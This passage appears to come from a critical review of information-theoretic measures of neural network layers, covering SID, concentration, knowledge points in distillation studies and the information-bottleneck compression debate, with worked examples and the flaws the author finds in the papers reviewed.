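- **A deliberate bottleneck.** In 2019, Ma and colleagues inserted a block that squeezes the feature through only 8 channels into ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. In 2022, they replaced a convolutional layer of VGG-16 and VGG-19 with one that has only four filters. SID rose clearly at the altered layer in both cases, as a measure of lost information should.
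- **Networks with different tasks.** They compared classifiers with autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce their input. An autoencoder has to carry enough information to rebuild the image and a classifier does not, but the SID curves were similar. This is what one would expect if SID mostly reflects how evenly sensitivity is spread.
- **Pruned networks.** They removed weights from VGG-16 and measured SID at the last layer. With 8.0% of the weights left, SID was lower by 0.033, so by this measure the pruned network discarded less information than the original.

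Ma and colleagues interpret the pruning result as the network losing its ability to remove redundant pixels. They also link it to adversarial examples, because the length of the smallest change that fooled the network fell from 0.00276 to 0.00109 after pruning. The link is imperfect because, with 38.0% of the weights left, the network had a slightly lower SID than the original but was slightly harder to fool (0.00281).

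Ma and colleagues stress that a high SID does not mean a poor feature, since a good classifier should discard irrelevant detail. This makes SID hard to interpret. They treat a lower SID as a weakness in the pruned networks but as preserved information in distilled networks, which learn from another network. A higher SID could likewise mean that a layer has removed noise or lost something useful.

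### Discarding the background

A third measure, concentration, partly addresses this ambiguity by comparing the background with the object:

concentration = (average H_i on the background) − (average H_i on the object)

A network that uses the object and not the background has a high concentration. For small noise, the constants cancel, and concentration is the average log-gradient on the object minus the average on the background. On the bird photographs, the VGG networks used the background more than AlexNet did in early layers but concentrated more on the bird in late ones. More accurate networks usually had higher concentration.

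This is useful evidence for bird classification, where the background should matter little. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that concentration is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the background. Even for birds, concentration does not track capacity, since it rose slightly when they replaced a layer of VGG-16 or VGG-19 with one that had only four filters. They suggest that the damaged networks encoded fewer but more discriminative features.

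The 2022 version also tests SID as an ordinary saliency map by treating pixels with low entropy as important. On the bird photographs, SID's localisation score with VGG-16 was 0.578, compared with 0.507 for Grad-CAM and 0.489 for layer-wise relevance propagation. With ResNet-50 it was 0.493, compared with 0.355 for Grad-CAM. The score is the share of pixels inside the bird's box that a map ranks as important, so it measures agreement with boxes drawn by people rather than capacity.

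In another test, they removed the least important pixels first and found that AlexNet's accuracy fell most slowly with the SID map. The paper does not state what replaced the removed pixels, a notable omission given its objection to hand-chosen values.

### Counting what a distilled network uses

Two further studies used SID to compare how much networks learn. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network instead of learning only from labelled images. In *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained students to match the teacher's activations at one fully connected layer, and compared them with baseline networks of the same design trained from labels alone.

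They divided each image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells, gave all pixels in a cell the same noise strength, and counted a cell as a "visual concept" if

H̄ − H_i > b

where H̄ is the average entropy of the background and b is usually 0.2. With natural logarithms and small noise, this counts the cells to which the feature is at least 22% more sensitive than to a typical background cell. A concept in this sense has no name and need not correspond to a recognisable part of a bird.

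For the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and the bird photographs, they found:

| Network | Concepts on the bird | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.50 | 0.68 |
| Student of a teacher trained from scratch | 29.57 | 0.75 |
| Student of a teacher pretrained on ImageNet | 43.77 | 0.84 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a network learns more concepts through distillation than through training on raw data. The table suggests that much of the gain came from the teacher's training data. The student learned about 7 more concepts than the baseline when its teacher was trained from scratch, and about 21 more when its teacher was pretrained on ImageNet. Most of the paper's comparisons use pretrained teachers and baselines without pretraining, so they don't isolate the effect of distillation.

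The gain also did not appear in every network. With ResNet-152 and the bird photographs, the baseline had slightly more concepts on the bird than the student at all three fully connected layers. In a test with mammal photographs, the VGG-16 student had 42.74 concepts at one layer, while its teacher had 38.76. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's higher background average H̄. But in their formula, a higher H̄ makes it easier for a cell to be counted, so on its own it would raise the teacher's total.

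Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, extended the study to text and three-dimensional shapes and renamed the concepts "knowledge points". They also varied the grid and the threshold. With 8 by 8 cells, the VGG-16 student had 10.06 points on the bird and the baseline had 6.47. With 28 by 28 cells, the student had 82.70 and the baseline 50.77. The student had more points at every setting, so that comparison is fairly robust. However, the number of points is meaningful only for a given grid, and the student's lead ranged from about 55% to more than 100%.

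The student that learned only from a teacher's ten final outputs had fewer knowledge points than a network trained from scratch, on both the object and the background. Zhang and colleagues explain that distillation from a small output mainly selects easy training examples and conveys little about the teacher's features, so they limit their explanation to distillation from intermediate layers. This may be right, but then the count of knowledge points does not explain why distillation works in general.

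Both studies also report that, during training, students usually reach their highest number of concepts sooner and discard fewer concepts, with exceptions in shallow networks such as AlexNet and VGG-11. Comparing stages of one network's training is a reasonable use of the measure, since the design, the images and the grid stay the same.

### How general is the measure?

Ma and colleagues describe SID as independent of the network's design and task because it is an entropy. The entropy formula is general, but they apply it to noise they designed, so SID's value depends on their assumptions about that noise.

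The most important assumption is that the noise is independent across pixels. Adding the same amount to both pixels never changes h = x₁ − x₂, so correlated noise could vary without limit in this direction, and its entropy would be infinite. For the copy (x₁, x₂), every change to the image changes the feature, so the highest possible entropy would stay at −1.96 bits. Correlated noise would distinguish the two features, which independent noise cannot do. But in the linear approximation, it would also give an infinite value for every layer with fewer activations than the image has pixel values, such as the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 activations for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. SID is finite for such layers because independent noise cannot be restricted to the combined changes that the layer ignores.

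The settings α, τ and β matter less. When the noise is small, raising the limit adds the same amount to the entropy of every pixel in every layer, so the order of the layers stays the same. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues found that a higher β raised SID, but SID still rose from block to block. With stronger noise, the order could change.

The limit must also be comparable across layers. Ma and colleagues assume that all inputs within it represent the same object. Zhang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the output changes at most κ times as much as the feature, so a small change in the feature changes the output only slightly. But κ can differ between layers, and δ_F² depends on how the layer responds to noise, not on how later layers respond to the feature. Two layers with the same normalised limit may therefore allow different changes in the output.

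Finally, SID describes one image at a time. Averaging its local sensitivities over a dataset still does not show whether the layer can distinguish the images. For example, the feature h has the same value for (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.2), and only a comparison between different images can reveal this loss of information.

### Mutual information over a dataset

The mutual information I(X; F) between the inputs X and a layer's features F compares images. Multiplying every activation by 4 does not change it, and it is the same for the features (x₁, x₂) and (3x₁, x₂). Tishby and colleagues introduced information-bottleneck theory in 1999, and Tishby and Zaslavsky applied it to deep networks in 2015, using I(X; F) to describe each layer as a further compression of the input.

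The difficulty is that standard networks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) explain in *Information Bottleneck* that if the inputs are continuous, the mutual information of a network with standard activation functions is infinite. With a finite dataset D, a randomly initialised network with invertible activation functions will almost certainly give different activations for every input, so the mutual information in every layer is log |D|, the highest possible value. They credit the finite-dataset result partly to Goldfeld and colleagues (2019).

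Researchers usually avoid these trivial values by sorting activations into bins, but the choice of bins then affects the result. Suppose four equally likely images give h values of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.6. These values are all different, so h carries 2 bits. If the bins have edges at multiples of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 fall into the same bin, and the estimate is 1.5 bits. Multiplying h by 4 puts all four values into separate bins and raises the estimate to 2 bits. An estimate with fixed bins can therefore depend on the scale of h, just as a feature-preserving mask does.

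Lorenzen and colleagues review a dispute centred on this problem. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a small network first learned about the labels and then compressed its inputs, and linked the compression to good performance on new data. They used 30 bins and the activation function tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. In 2018, Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has no upper limit, and found no compression. They attributed the earlier result to tanh values collecting near −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby said that their critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly. Goldfeld and colleagues studied networks with added noise, where the mutual information is neither infinite nor trivial, and traced compression to activations that cluster.

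Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to estimate mutual information by training networks whose activations can take only 256 values, which let them calculate it exactly. One of their experiments used all 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs, so the mutual information could be at most 12 bits. They found compression in the output layer in every experiment, but among the hidden layers they found it only in the last one with tanh and in none with ReLU. The compression originally observed was therefore not just an effect of binning, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it does not always occur.

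These exact values are of limited use as a measure of capacity. Lorenzen and colleagues found that even at this low precision, networks with many neurons per layer lost no information, so their layers would all receive the same maximum value. Mutual information also measures only whether the activations distinguish the inputs, not whether the later layers can use the difference.

Ma and colleagues distinguish SID from mutual information in a table in their 2019 paper, which lists SID as easier to compute and as covering a small range of features around a single image. The 2022 version nevertheless connects the two in a proof that high concentration usually means high efficiency, I(F; Y)/I(X; F), where Y is the correct label. The proof requires H(X | F), the average uncertainty about the image that remains once the feature is known, but uses SID instead.

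The two-pixel example shows why this substitution fails. With black and white pixels, the remaining uncertainty is zero for the copy (x₁, x₂) and 0.5 bits for h, but SID is the same for both. The proof also treats concentration as a difference between total entropies, although the definition uses per-pixel averages, which give a different result whenever the object and the background have different areas. Concentration may well correlate with accuracy on bird photographs, but this proof does not explain why.
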